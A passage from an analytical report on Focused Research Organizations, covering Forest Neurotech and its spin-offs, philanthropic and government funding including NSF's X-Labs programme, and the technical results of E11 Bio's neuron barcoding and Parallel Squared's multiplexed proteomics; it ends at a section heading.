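Few FROs have had time to finish. E11 Bio and Cultivarium started in 2021, so a five-year term would end in 2026 and a seven-year term in 2028. In autumn 2025 Marblestone and Gamick reported a "first wave" of transitions, but they did not list the FROs involved or where each had gone.

They also wrote about teams that had to work through difficult changes of strategy and staff, again without naming any. This is good evidence that some FROs have changed course, but they don't say how often this happened or give an example of a team that shrank or closed after failing at a go/no-go point. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that no FRO has closed, because an organization raising money for new FROs has little reason to publicize a failure. Without a record of such outcomes, donors can't tell whether the go/no-go points have ever stopped any work.

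For one FRO, Forest Neurotech, outside reporters have described much of what happened, and its story tests several of the arguments above.

### Forest Neurotech: reading the brain with sound

Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest on research from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and launched it in October 2023. The Los Angeles Business Journal listed Norman as chief executive, Aflalo as chief science officer and Biederman as chief technology officer, and reported a $14 million gift for the work.

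Forest set out to build a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read, and sometimes change, brain activity. Most use electrodes, which detect the electrical signals of neurons directly, but only those of neurons close by. Even the most ambitious implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Surgeons have to implant the electrodes, which can damage tissue and leave scars that weaken the signal.

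Forest used functional ultrasound instead. The device sends pulses of sound into the brain and records the echoes. Moving blood changes the echoes differently from still tissue, so a computer can pick out the blood by comparing many pulses sent in quick succession. When neurons become active, more blood flows to the vessels around them, so changes in flow show which regions are working. Norman told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound can reach most or all of the brain and still show detail down to a tenth of a millimetre. Ultrasound can also alter neurons' activity, so one device might both read the brain and treat it.

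The method has two main weaknesses. It measures blood flow, which responds to neurons after a delay, so it gives a slower and less direct picture than an electrode does. Bone also weakens and distorts ultrasound, so the brain is much easier to see through an opening in the skull than through the skull itself.

Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* lists three aims for the project. The largest was to sense and influence activity across the whole brain, which no existing method can do. The device would also be a platform for "brain apps", so that doctors could apply it to a new illness by changing only the software. Finally, Forest planned to share data standards, algorithms and other tools with neuroscientists and doctors. Its March 2024 announcement on Business Wire again said that the wider scientific community would be able to use its tools, research and discoveries.

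To save time, Forest made a five-year agreement to use Butterfly Network's ultrasound chip instead of designing its own. Butterfly builds the parts that send and receive sound onto a silicon chip, where a traditional probe uses crystals. According to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech*, the deal included $20 million for Butterfly in licence fees, chip purchases, services and milestone payments. Forest paid $3.5 million of this on signing, and Butterfly expected a further payment for each unit sold if the device reached the market.

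Marblestone and Gamick say that the partnership saved Forest months of work and a good deal of risk. The $20 million commitment was also large, equal to the smallest standard FRO budget and two fifths of the biggest. The agreement led to a scanner called Forest 1, which is smaller than a car's key fob. According to Forest Neurotech's *Ultrasound Technology*, it can image and stimulate both surface and deep regions of the human brain. By January 2026, researchers in Britain were studying a miniature Forest device in an early safety trial.

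The choice of chip limits how public the tool can be. Forest can publish its software and results, but a laboratory that wants to copy the scanner needs chips that one company controls.

### Merge, Bridge and Arbor

While running Forest, Norman began to think about a start-up that could take the technology to more people. Around September 2024, less than a year after the launch, the person who wrote the Core Memory article introduced him to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The writer is therefore well informed about how the company began, but not a disinterested source.

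The result was Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. That is five times the largest standard FRO budget. Norman and Aflalo co-founded it with the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro, the technology entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, Altman is taking part in a personal capacity.

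WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* describes the company as a spin-off of Forest, a connection the magazine had first reported the month before. Merge has more in common with Forest in its people than in its technology. Both use ultrasound, but Merge wants to put proteins into the brain that attach to neurons and make their activity detectable by ultrasound. This could avoid relying on blood flow, which gives a slow and indirect signal. Much of the early work on this approach came from Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech.

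Merge's plan is also far less certain than Forest's. Gene therapy would presumably have to deliver the proteins, and no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Even a suitable one might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per adult. Blania expects the work to take many years, and Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs* quotes the company's launch statement about thinking "in decades rather than years". A five-year nonprofit would have been a poor fit for such a long and uncertain project.

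In 2026 Biederman founded Bridge Neurotech, which aims to read the brain through the skull without surgery. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reported in October that it had raised $13.5 million and would license Butterfly's chips. Bridge uses functional ultrasound, which Biederman had worked on at Forest, and AI models to interpret the signals. It was recruiting healthy adults in California for its first human study, along with people who have certain implants in place of part of the skull. Bridge will compete with the company that his two former co-founders helped start.

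When Merge launched, WIRED reported, citing Convergent, that Forest would continue as a nonprofit and collaborate with the new company. *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium* (2026), an article on the trade site Inside BCI, reports that Forest did continue, but became Arbor Neuroscience in September 2026, with Sabes as its new chief executive. Sabes is a UCSF professor emeritus and was one of the founding scientists at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. He argues that doctors who stimulate the brain cannot reliably predict the effect on the patient, and he calls this practice "poke and hope". Arbor's emphasis differs from Forest's, and its premise is that ultrasound can track people's brains over time and provide the data to make such predictions.

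The new aim uses the same technique but is narrower. Forest wanted to build a general platform for reading and influencing the whole brain, while Arbor wants to make one kind of treatment more reliable. This may be a sensible response to what the team learned, which the flexible milestones are supposed to allow. It could also be what was left after the founders had taken the more commercial ideas elsewhere. Public sources don't show which explanation is right. Inside BCI, a small site, refers to Arbor as a company but does not report a change in its nonprofit status.

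### Did the public get its tool?

The favourable view of Forest is that philanthropy paid for a risky first stage and investors then took over. Marblestone told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that an FRO might eventually lead to billion-dollar companies, but that trying to guarantee and capture all that value from the start would be self-defeating. Within three years of its launch, Forest had helped produce a miniature scanner for imaging the human brain, and its founders had gone on to two companies with more than $265 million between them. On this view, Forest reached the ".com" outcome early, and a nonprofit remains to do the research that companies won't.

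Investors' enthusiasm may weaken the case for having used an FRO. Convergent's test is that a project that can be a start-up should be one, and by January 2026 investors were willing to fund ultrasound interfaces. But they may not have been willing in 2023, when nobody had built Forest's device, and most of the later money went to a company with a different technical plan and a famous backer. Forest seems more likely to have brought commercial work on ultrasound forward than to have done something companies would never have tried. If so, donors can take credit for the time saved, which may be only a few years.

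It is harder to tell what the public received in return. Formally, Forest is still committed to sharing its tools, and Convergent's rule about free use in research still applies. But neither WIRED nor Core Memory reports the terms on which Merge can use Forest's inventions, what the nonprofit receives in exchange, or how many outside laboratories have one of Forest's scanners. Those facts would show whether Forest produced a shared research tool or mainly prepared people to found companies.

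The case also shows a weakness in how FROs pay their leaders. They get a salary but no shares, so a successful founder's best-paid next step may be to start a company in the same field. That gives founders a reason to favour work that would help the company over duller work that would help other researchers. Neither outlet reports that this happened at Forest. An FRO's board still has to guard against it, and could do so by publishing the licence whenever a founder starts a related business.

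A five-year term for Forest would have run until October 2028, about when its agreement with Butterfly was due to end. If other laboratories can get the scanner and use the data by then, the donors will have paid for a public tool as well as helping two companies start.

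## Who pays: philanthropy, the UK and the US government

Two of Forest's donors had already paid for other FROs. Eric Schmidt promised Forest $14 million in March 2024, and Convergent Research listed Griffin Catalyst, hedge fund founder Ken Griffin's philanthropy, among Forest's other supporters. Philanthropists like these paid for Convergent's first ten FROs. Governments began funding FROs later and set their own conditions.

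### Philanthropists

Convergent began with one main backer. When Schmidt Futures spun it out in October 2021, it presented Convergent as the first member of a network that would help promising projects diversify their funding (Schmidt Futures, 2021). Convergent seems to have succeeded in diversifying its own. Convergent Research's *About us* reports a total of almost $400 million since 2021, from more than 30 people and institutions, for almost a dozen FROs, or about $35 million per FRO, which is in the middle of the standard range.

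The largest gift with published details came in March 2023, when Schmidt Futures and Griffin committed $50 million to launch two FROs (Schmidt Futures, 2023). The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) was to measure the proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the usual cost, and EvE Bio was to produce the largest public dataset of how drugs interact with human proteins. The gift doubled Convergent's portfolio from two FROs to four. Convergent had received more than 300 ideas for new FROs, which suggests that demand far exceeded the money available.

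Private donors can act quickly and back projects that a committee would reject. They can also get closely involved. Schmidt told Forbes (*Why Billionaires Ken Griffin and Eric Schmidt Are Spending $50 Million*) that he had interviewed possible founding teams and helped determine their technical challenges, goals and milestones. He said every Convergent FRO faced a go/no-go decision after two years.

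The drawback is that donors' interests influence which gaps get filled. Schmidt Futures presented both 2023 projects as routes to treating diseases such as Alzheimer's, and it is easier to ask for money to cure Alzheimer's than to fix data standards. In June 2023 Wu noted that Convergent had funded only life science FROs. That focus could also reflect the founders' background in neuroscience, and Convergent has since moved into mathematics and ocean carbon.

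### Raising more money halfway through

Cvitkovic and colleagues described an FRO's funding as "mostly upfront". But Convergent invites donors to join projects already running, which suggests that some FROs start without all the money they will need.

Raising a second round of funding is harder for an FRO than for a start-up. A start-up that has made progress can sell new shares at a higher price to buyers who profit if it continues to do well, but an FRO has no shares to sell. A donor who arrives in the third year gets less credit than the first donors, has little say over the plan and may see no users yet. If the first experiments have failed, the team needs more money when it has the least to show for what it has spent.

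The people most likely to help are those who already believe in the project. Schmidt, whose philanthropy had created Convergent, provided $14 million for Forest about five months after it launched. But an FRO that depends on one or two such supporters is in trouble if they lose interest. Agreeing on a reserve for delays at the start would reduce this risk, though it would tie up money that could help launch another team.

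Philanthropic funding is also small relative to the need. Convergent has raised roughly $80 million a year. At that rate, it would take 25 to 125 years to raise the $2 billion to $10 billion needed to fill its estimated 100 to 200 gaps. Wu argued in 2023 that private giving could not compare with government spending on research, and she urged American agencies to ask for money to try FROs. Most already had the legal power to try them through "other transactions", flexible agreements that are neither ordinary grants nor standard contracts. She listed only the Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as lacking that power.

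### Britain

The British government moved first, promising up to £50 million in March 2023 for new kinds of research institution, including FROs. It also said it would work with Schmidt Futures to attract private money. Bind Research, a nonprofit, got its public funding through the Research Ventures Catalyst, a government programme for such institutions, rather than through Convergent. Bind wants to make disordered proteins usable as drug targets. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, but a disordered protein has no fixed shape and so offers no reliable pocket.

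ARIA followed in April 2026 with £14 million for Meridial and £7 million for Echo Labs, the two winners of its selection round with Convergent. Meridial is building a microscope system to track synapses, the connections between neurons, in living animals. Most maps of these connections come from tissue removed from the brain, so each map shows a single moment. To study how learning or a drug changes the connections, researchers have to compare different animals and infer what happened in between. Meridial aims to follow the same connections over long periods, both within one brain region and between distant ones. Its founder and chief executive, Mehmet Fisek, hopes drug developers will use the system to test treatments for brain disorders.

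Echo Labs aims to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, much as meteorologists do with the weather. Ecological data are slow and expensive to collect, existing datasets are often incompatible, and current models are poor at showing how an ecosystem changes. Echo plans to make large-scale measurements and train machine-learning models on them. The result would be a continuously updated model that could warn of an ecosystem's collapse. Echo's chief executive, Kaja Wasik, expects governments and financial firms to use it as well as scientists.

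Both projects fit subjects that ARIA had already chosen, as the call required. Meridial's subject is brain interfaces, and Echo's is observing the planet and making ecosystems more resilient. Echo's award was below the call's £10 million minimum, and ARIA did not explain why in its announcement.

Echo may have the harder transition when its award ends. A microscope design is still useful after a few years without changes, but a live model of ecosystems needs new measurements for as long as people rely on it. Unless a government or a group of paying customers pays for them, the model will soon go out of date.

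### How the idea reached Washington

The US government took longer to endorse FROs, although Rodriques and Marblestone had written their 2020 proposal for it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that federal agencies use long-term agreements to support FROs, or similar bodies, that apply AI and other new technologies to basic science. The recommendation included no budget or target number of organizations.

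Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supplied both the next month. In IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, he proposed 25 independent "X-Labs", each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The programme would cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion. At most 70% of the labs could renew for a second term, which would make room for new ones.

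Watney divided the awards into four types. The first would fund institutes where excellent scientists follow their own ideas; Convergent would not call these institutes FROs. The second would fund FROs and similar teams, each working to remove one defined bottleneck. The third would fund organizations that find and support new projects, and Watney named Convergent as a model. The fourth, planning grants of $1 million to $3 million, would let new teams test an idea before applying for a full award.

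Watney argued that federal grants are the wrong size and structure for this work. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health pays one senior scientist about $600,000 a year for three to five years. That is too little to train a large AI model or employ a permanent team of engineers. He pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from Google DeepMind, and that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, came from the philanthropically funded Arc Institute.

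These examples support only part of his case. Ordinary grants did not produce the models, but a company and a private institute did. AlphaFold learned from a public database of protein structures that scientists, many of them funded by ordinary grants, had filled over several decades. The better argument for public money is that companies will build such a model only when it suits them and may not share it.

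### NSF X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, adopted the idea in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs. Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that NSF planned awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. In May 2026 NSF launched the programme as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

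In Phase 0, which lasts nine to twelve months, a team receives up to $1.5 million to plan its milestones, budget and legal structure. NSF then decides which teams enter Phase 1, where they can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years. Teams that pass a second review continue to Phase 2, which has no fixed length. NSF may add a Phase 3 if it thinks more funding is in the national interest.

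Three years at the maximum rate would bring a lab $150 million, three times the largest standard FRO budget. Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, reported that perhaps half a dozen labs might get as much as $300 million each over six years. At that price, $1.5 billion would pay for five labs, compared with 30 to 75 standard FROs.

NSF has announced five topics. In May it opened the first two, on scientific instruments for sensing and imaging and on parts for connecting quantum systems. In September it added Computation at the Limit of Physics, From Sequence to Function, and Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems, which it has since renamed Super Intelligence for Physical Systems.

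None of the five topics is AI safety, interpretability or alignment. Some alignment tooling would also be hard to fit under another topic, because NSF's general rules exclude both technologies that already attract substantial private investment and proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed. A shared set of environments for testing AI models could fall under both exclusions. NSF asked the public in September to suggest further topics, so AI safety could still be added.

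The first selections are in instrumentation. On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams. One is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, molecule by molecule. Another, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with researchers at Mass General Brigham, aims to build microscopes that use light to measure the molecular state of cells without destroying the cells.

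The seven awards total at most $10.5 million, so NSF has not yet made any large commitments. Its staff originally spoke of funding two to four teams per topic in the first phase and only one or two after it. If NSF keeps to one or two, at least five of the seven teams will not be funded beyond the first phase.

### How X-Labs differ from FROs

Both models give a full-time team one mission and judge it by milestones. They differ in most other respects.

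| | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million to $50 million in total | Up to $1.5 million for planning, then up to $50 million a year |
| Term | Three to seven years | About three to four years to the end of Phase 1, with possible renewals |
| Payment | Mostly in advance | After NSF accepts each milestone |
| Product | A public good, which may be a dataset | A new platform technology, ready for private investment |
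| Inventions | Free research use for academics and nonprofits | The lab owns them and must plan for wide access and commercial use |
| Control | A subsidiary with Convergent staff on its board | No parent may control its spending, hiring, inventions or board |

The most important difference between X-Labs and FROs is the intended product. NSF wants X-Labs to take a technology from an early concept or prototype to a "commercially viable" platform that private investors can expand. An FRO can also lead to a company, but Convergent treats that as one of three ways to reach users.

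NSF's call for proposals requires results that go "beyond the generation of papers and scientific datasets". This could exclude a team like EvE Bio, whose main product is a public dataset, unless it promised something more, such as a new technology for making the measurements. Software that thousands of researchers use for free might also seem weaker than an instrument that a company could sell.

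The gap is narrower than NSF's commercial language suggests. NSF requires each lab to explain how it will make its platform widely accessible and, like Convergent, rules out work that industry already funds heavily. Its examples of platforms include the internet and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA), both of which became very useful to science as well as to business. But if an X-Lab has to choose between a free tool and one that investors like, choosing the one investors like will make its next review easier.

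Payment by milestone also changes how a team works. An X-Lab gets some regular money for filing quarterly reports, but NSF does not intend this to cover all the salaries of a large lab. Most of the money depends on measurable technical results, which NSF must accept before it pays. A hypothetical lab of 40 people who cost $350,000 each would need $14 million a year. If $4 million of that came from reports, the lab could pay only 11 people in a year without a technical result.

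NSF expects good teams to miss some of their riskier milestones, lets them renegotiate, and does not require a perfect score for Phase 2. But a lab with no savings still has a strong reason to promise milestones it is sure it can meet. Philanthropic money could cover the gaps between payments, and NSF encourages labs to find partners. An X-Lab's leaders may therefore spend time raising funds, which an FRO's upfront budget was supposed to prevent.

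NSF's independence rules are a problem for Convergent, whose FROs are subsidiaries with Convergent staff on their boards. An established organization can host a team during Phase 0, but by Phase 1 the team must control its own money, hiring and inventions, and it can't share a board with a parent. Theia Labs would probably have to separate from Convergent, or at least greatly loosen its ties, to receive the larger Phase 1 award.

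Government money also comes with restrictions on location and leadership. The work must take place in the United States, and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot hold senior positions. NSF must approve any change in a lab's senior staff. A private donor could ask for similar terms but would have no legal duty to.

### The argument over X-Labs

Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, defends the programme in the Federation's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). He calls it a small bet, at about 2% of NSF's research budget, on a model that donors have already tested. He also cites precedents, including a brain institute that the philanthropist Paul Allen funded with $100 million in 2003. Its atlas of the mouse brain later became a foundation for the federal BRAIN Initiative. Correa helped to promote the FRO idea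 himself, having supported the original proposal in 2020.

The 2% figure is about right, since $1.5 billion over ten years averages $150 million a year and NSF's research directorates have $8.1 billion this year. It is less clear whether donors have tested the model well enough, because few FROs have finished and the successes Correa lists are early results. X-Labs are also much larger than FROs and pay for different things, so even a perfect record for FROs would not show that X-Labs will work.

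Many scientists object less to the idea than to where the money might come from. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that one unit for mathematics and physical sciences learned from a memo of 18 June that its budget of about $260 million would fall by 30%. The biology directorate lost $200 million. NSF's overall budget had dropped by only 3%, and Congress had not set aside any of it for X-Labs. Mervis's unnamed sources suspected that NSF was making the cuts to pay for the new programme.

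Correa calls this inaccurate and says that X-Labs are funded from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which runs the programme. X-Labs cost less per year on average than the cut to biology alone, which partly supports him. In August, Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a White House project. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) described a plan to take money from NSF and other agencies for the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for AI in science. If the missing money is going there, X-Labs explain only a small part of the cuts.

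Universities still have reason to worry, because NSF would fund labs outside universities from the same overall budget that funds university research. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, an earlier version of Watney's idea published by Rebuilding.tech, proposed to pay for 20 labs by reallocating the budgets of NSF and two other agencies. Watney later presented X-Labs as a complement to ordinary grants, which is easier to believe when NSF's budget is growing than when the White House wants to cut it by more than half.

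Some critics dislike the commercial emphasis itself. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that the administration was trying to cut basic research and put the money into an experiment (*National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*). Watney shares some of this concern and told Zhang he would love to see the model applied to more basic, open-ended research.

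Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, makes a more general objection in a Science essay summarized by Pacheco-Torgal (2026). He accepts that grants are slow and conservative, but argues that institutes with large block awards develop their own hierarchies and rigid habits, and concentrate power in a few hands. He adds that grants let scientists move between institutions and try several funders, and help train graduate students.

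His criticism applies better to permanent institutes than to a team with a closing date, which has less time to grow rigid. But NSF can renew an X-Lab more than once and has set no equivalent of Watney's 70% limit. His point about training is also strong. Phase 1 requires the core leaders to work full time for the lab, and a young scientist who joins may leave with few papers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025) suggested that students could work full time in a lab while their universities still received tuition, and that professors could join for short terms. Labs could also pay universities to use their equipment.

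Any American organization, including a university, can apply for Phase 0, and MIT's team has a place. A university that hosts a successful team must then give up control of the team's spending and ownership of its inventions. Many universities will find this hard to accept after providing the people and the laboratory.

Oversight may be the most serious problem, because the flexible contracts free the labs from many of the usual rules and each of the few large awards matters more than an ordinary grant. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, and the agency still had no permanent director when it launched X-Labs. Outside experts review the proposals, but an NSF official makes the final selection and can consider the balance of the whole group of projects. Correa wants simple public reporting of what NSF paid for and what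 each lab produced. NSF could start by publishing each lab's milestones and the payments made for them, which would also show outsiders how often teams renegotiate their goals.

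## What the laboratory and climate projects have produced

Supporters of X-Labs point to what FROs have already built, so the early results now matter beyond the donors who paid for them. E11 Bio and the Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) have each published a new method and measured how much it improves on older ones. Cultivarium has released several kits for engineering microbes. Other teams are making datasets, computer models and telescopes, whose success has to be measured differently.

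### E11 Bio: telling neurons apart

To map the brain's wiring, researchers usually cut tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from one image to the next. The branches of different neurons are so tightly packed that the software often joins two neurons or breaks one into pieces, and people must then find and fix the mistakes. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent project in which about 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million corrections by hand, or over 650 per neuron. Each lost slice also leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it.

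These corrections, called proofreading, would account for most of the cost of a whole-brain map. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapted a Wellcome Trust report's estimates for one mouse brain: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing the images by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Payne put proofreading at more than 95% of the total, though these figures imply roughly 85% to 95%.

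E11's method, PRISM, gives each neuron a label that software can read. Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to following one line on a black-and-white underground map, which would be much easier if each line had its own colour. Other scientists had already coloured neurons with fluorescent proteins, but about seven proteins give only 128 combinations. RNA labels allow far more combinations, but RNA does not fill the whole cell, so it can't show where a neuron's branches run. PRISM uses proteins that fill the cell, which researchers tell apart with antibodies.

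1. The team attaches 18 different short tags to a green fluorescent protein, which makes 18 versions of it. It packs the genes for these versions into viruses and injects the mixture into a mouse's brain.
2. Each neuron catches a random few of the viruses and makes the corresponding proteins, which spread along its branches. This combination is the neuron's barcode. Eighteen tags allow 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 barcodes.
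3. The team later slices the brain and sets the slices in a gel that swells to five times its original size. The swelling pulls tiny structures apart, so a light microscope can show details that would otherwise need an electron microscope.
4. Antibodies carrying dyes stick to a few of the tags at a time. The team photographs the tissue, strips the antibodies off with heat, and repeats the process with different ones.
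5. Software traces the neurons from the combined images.

The software uses the barcodes twice. It first draws boundaries between neurons using their shapes and barcodes, so touching branches with different barcodes stay separate. The team sets it to split a neuron into pieces when a boundary is uncertain, because a piece that wrongly combines two neurons has a mixed barcode that identifies neither. The software then joins nearby pieces whose barcodes match, even if there is a gap between them.

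The pilot study covered about 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimetres) of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compared PRISM with similar software that used only one colour. The main score is the average distance the software follows a branch before making a mistake, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Using barcodes to draw the boundaries raised the score about fourfold, from 0.046 to 0.18, and cut the number of corrections needed from 1,466 to 690.

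Joining the pieces then raised the score from 0.446 to 0.610 in a smaller test region, a gain of over a third. Payne and colleagues report a two- to fourfold gain from this step across their measures, and an eightfold combined gain in tracing distance. The improvement therefore seems to depend a good deal on the region and the measure. The barcodes also let the software cross gaps of a few microns in the real images. In simulated gaps, it could match some pieces hundreds of microns apart, although mistakes became more likely as the gap widened.

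The same images show where the synapses are, because the antibodies also labelled five proteins found there. Electron microscopes can't identify particular proteins by themselves. Park and colleagues used this information to study thorny excrescences, which are clusters of large synapses on some hippocampal neurons, and found that neighbouring ones tend to be similar in size. The correlation was modest, at 0.37, but the finding is new, and the tool that produced it is still in its pilot stage.

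PRISM does not yet produce a wiring map. Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the pilot had a barcode. If half of all cells have one, about a quarter of connections will join two barcoded neurons. A complete map would need another stain that shows every cell, which E11 describes as a next step.

There may also be too few distinct barcodes. In the pilot, four fifths of the barcoded cells had a unique barcode, but simulations suggest that only half would in a group of about 5,000. Some duplication is tolerable because the software compares only pieces that lie close together, but it matters more when a lost slice leaves a wide gap. More tags would help a great deal, since 30 would allow more than a billion combinations.

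### How far E11 is from a hundredfold saving

The eightfold gain is in tracing distance, and E11's goal is a hundredfold cut in the cost of a map. Suppose proofreading makes up a share f of today's cost. If a new method cuts proofreading by a factor a and all other costs by a factor b, the total falls by a factor of

1 / (f/a + (1 − f)/b)

Taking Payne's figure of 95% for f gives these results:

| Proofreading cut | Other costs cut | Total cost cut |
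|---|---|---|
| 8 times | not at all | about 6 times |
| 8 times | 10 times | about 8 times |
| completely | not at all | 20 times |
| 190 times | 10 times | 100 times |

A tenfold cut in other costs is consistent with Payne's plan, which relies on cheaper microscopes and more efficient software. Even with that cut, E11 would have to make proofreading about 190 times cheaper to reach its goal. The rows that use the eightfold figure are also optimistic, because they assume that tracing eight times as far cuts proofreading to an eighth. The hundredfold saving is therefore still a projection, although the team has an obvious way to improve because it can add many more tags.

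In December 2024 Payne planned to increase the volume imaged about tenfold each year and reach a whole mouse brain within five years. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 50,000 times the size of the pilot, so that rate would be just about enough. To stay on schedule, E11 would need to image around one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. The paper on the pilot came out in September 2025, several months later than planned. In May 2026 the newest entries on E11 Bio's *Latest Blog* were from October 2025 and covered the release of the pilot's methods and data. Even a seven-year term for E11 would be over by Payne's deadline for the whole brain, the end of 2029, so another organization may have to finish the map.

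E11 has released its code and images, and other laboratories can get the DNA for the tags from Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*. As Payne and colleagues say, a laboratory needs no special equipment beyond a fluorescence microscope, but the work is harder than this suggests. A new user has to inject viruses into animals, obtain a large set of matching antibodies and stain the same tissue many times. For the pilot, chemists at the Francis Crick Institute in London had to make one ingredient of the gel because commercial supplies varied in quality.

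The pilot was also a collaboration between an FRO and other laboratories. E11 led the development of the methods and analysed the images, while Rodriques's laboratory at the Crick led the work of collecting them. Boyden's laboratory at MIT and one at a Max Planck institute in Germany were also partners. This weakens the claim that such projects need a separate organization, but supports the more modest claim that a full-time engineering team can add something to what university laboratories do. None of these partners counts as an outside user, and E11 was still looking for early adopters when it released PRISM.

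Other approaches to brain mapping are also improving. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. A mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, so this does not make PRISM unnecessary. But newer software can also correct mistakes by using a neuron's overall shape. Park and colleagues want to combine such software with barcodes. If the software becomes good enough to work without them, the barcodes will save much less money.

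Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists uses for cheap brain maps, from treating brain disorders to, more speculatively, making AI safer. Most of these uses need maps of many brains, so they depend on the cost goal being met as well as on PRISM working.

### Parallel Squared: measuring more samples at once

PTI, which began work in 2023, aims to make it practical to measure the proteins in thousands of individual cells. Biologists often measure DNA or RNA instead because it is easier, but neither shows how a cell has chemically changed its proteins after making them. These changes matter in Alzheimer's disease, where a protein called tau gains too many phosphate groups and forms tangles inside neurons.

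The main instrument for this work is a mass spectrometer, which identifies proteins by weighing their fragments. A scientist cuts the proteins in a sample into short pieces called peptides and sends them through a narrow column, which different peptides leave at different times. The machine gives the peptides an electric charge and measures their mass relative to that charge. One run often takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the next sample can't start until it finishes. A scientist working around the clock could measure about 100 cells a day, McCarty estimates in *How to Scale Proteomics*, an article whose reporting Convergent supported.

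PTI runs several samples through the machine together and tells them apart with chemical tags, which are small molecules that attach to peptides. The versions of a tag are chemically alike but contain heavier or lighter forms of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, so each has a different weight. If nine cells contain the same peptide, the machine records nine peaks, one per cell, at known distances from one another. The height of each peak shows how much of the peptide that cell contained.

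PTI's co-founder Nikolai Slavov, a professor at Northeastern University, had developed this approach with colleagues before the institute opened. *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* (2022) describes a version with three tags. Adding more tags is difficult because the peaks start to overlap, and some tags make peptides harder to detect. PTI's chemists therefore screened 576 compounds for one that would make peptides easier to identify, and produced the best one in nine versions. The institute also wrote a program called JMod to separate overlapping peaks. It treats each measured pattern as the sum of signals from several peptides and finds the mixture that fits best.

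In May 2025 the team posted its methods on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before journals publish them. With nine tags, the team measured 240 samples a day. It collected 28,359 protein measurements in the time an untagged method took to collect 4,340, which is about six and a half times as much data from nine times as many samples.

PTI then developed timePlex, a method that starts new samples before the previous ones have finished. It sends in three batches a few minutes apart, so the same peptide reaches the detector at a different time from each batch. The software identifies the batch by the arrival time and the sample within it by the weight of the tag. Three batches of nine make 27 samples in one run, without needing a better mass spectrometer. This is presumably the "nearly 30-fold" increase that Marblestone and Gamick cite.

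The improvement is 27-fold compared with one untagged sample per run, but ninefold compared with the three tags that Slavov's group already had. Each run of the combined method holds three times as many samples as a run with nine tags alone, but the daily rate only roughly doubles, to more than 500 samples. That is about five times McCarty's estimate of 100 cells a day.

*Blood proteomics for quantitative biomarkers of cellular therapies* describes a widely used family of tags that can handle 18 samples in one run, and recently 35, which is more than PTI's 27. Scientists generally use those tags with a method in which the machine selects particular peptides to break up and examine. PTI's tags work with data-independent acquisition, in which the machine breaks up everything within a range of masses, so it is less likely to miss a peptide in one sample that it found in another. PTI's advance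 is to run much larger batches with this method.

Other scientists seem to have been working on similar methods. *SynchroSep-MS*, a paper from July 2025, also describes running several separations in parallel for one mass spectrometer, so a company or university might have produced something like timePlex before long. PTI's large screen for better tags looks less likely to have happened elsewhere, because each useful result takes a lot of routine chemistry. By August, the team had tested 10,000 tags in 2025 and was using the data to predict which designs would work.

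### How far Parallel Squared is from its goals

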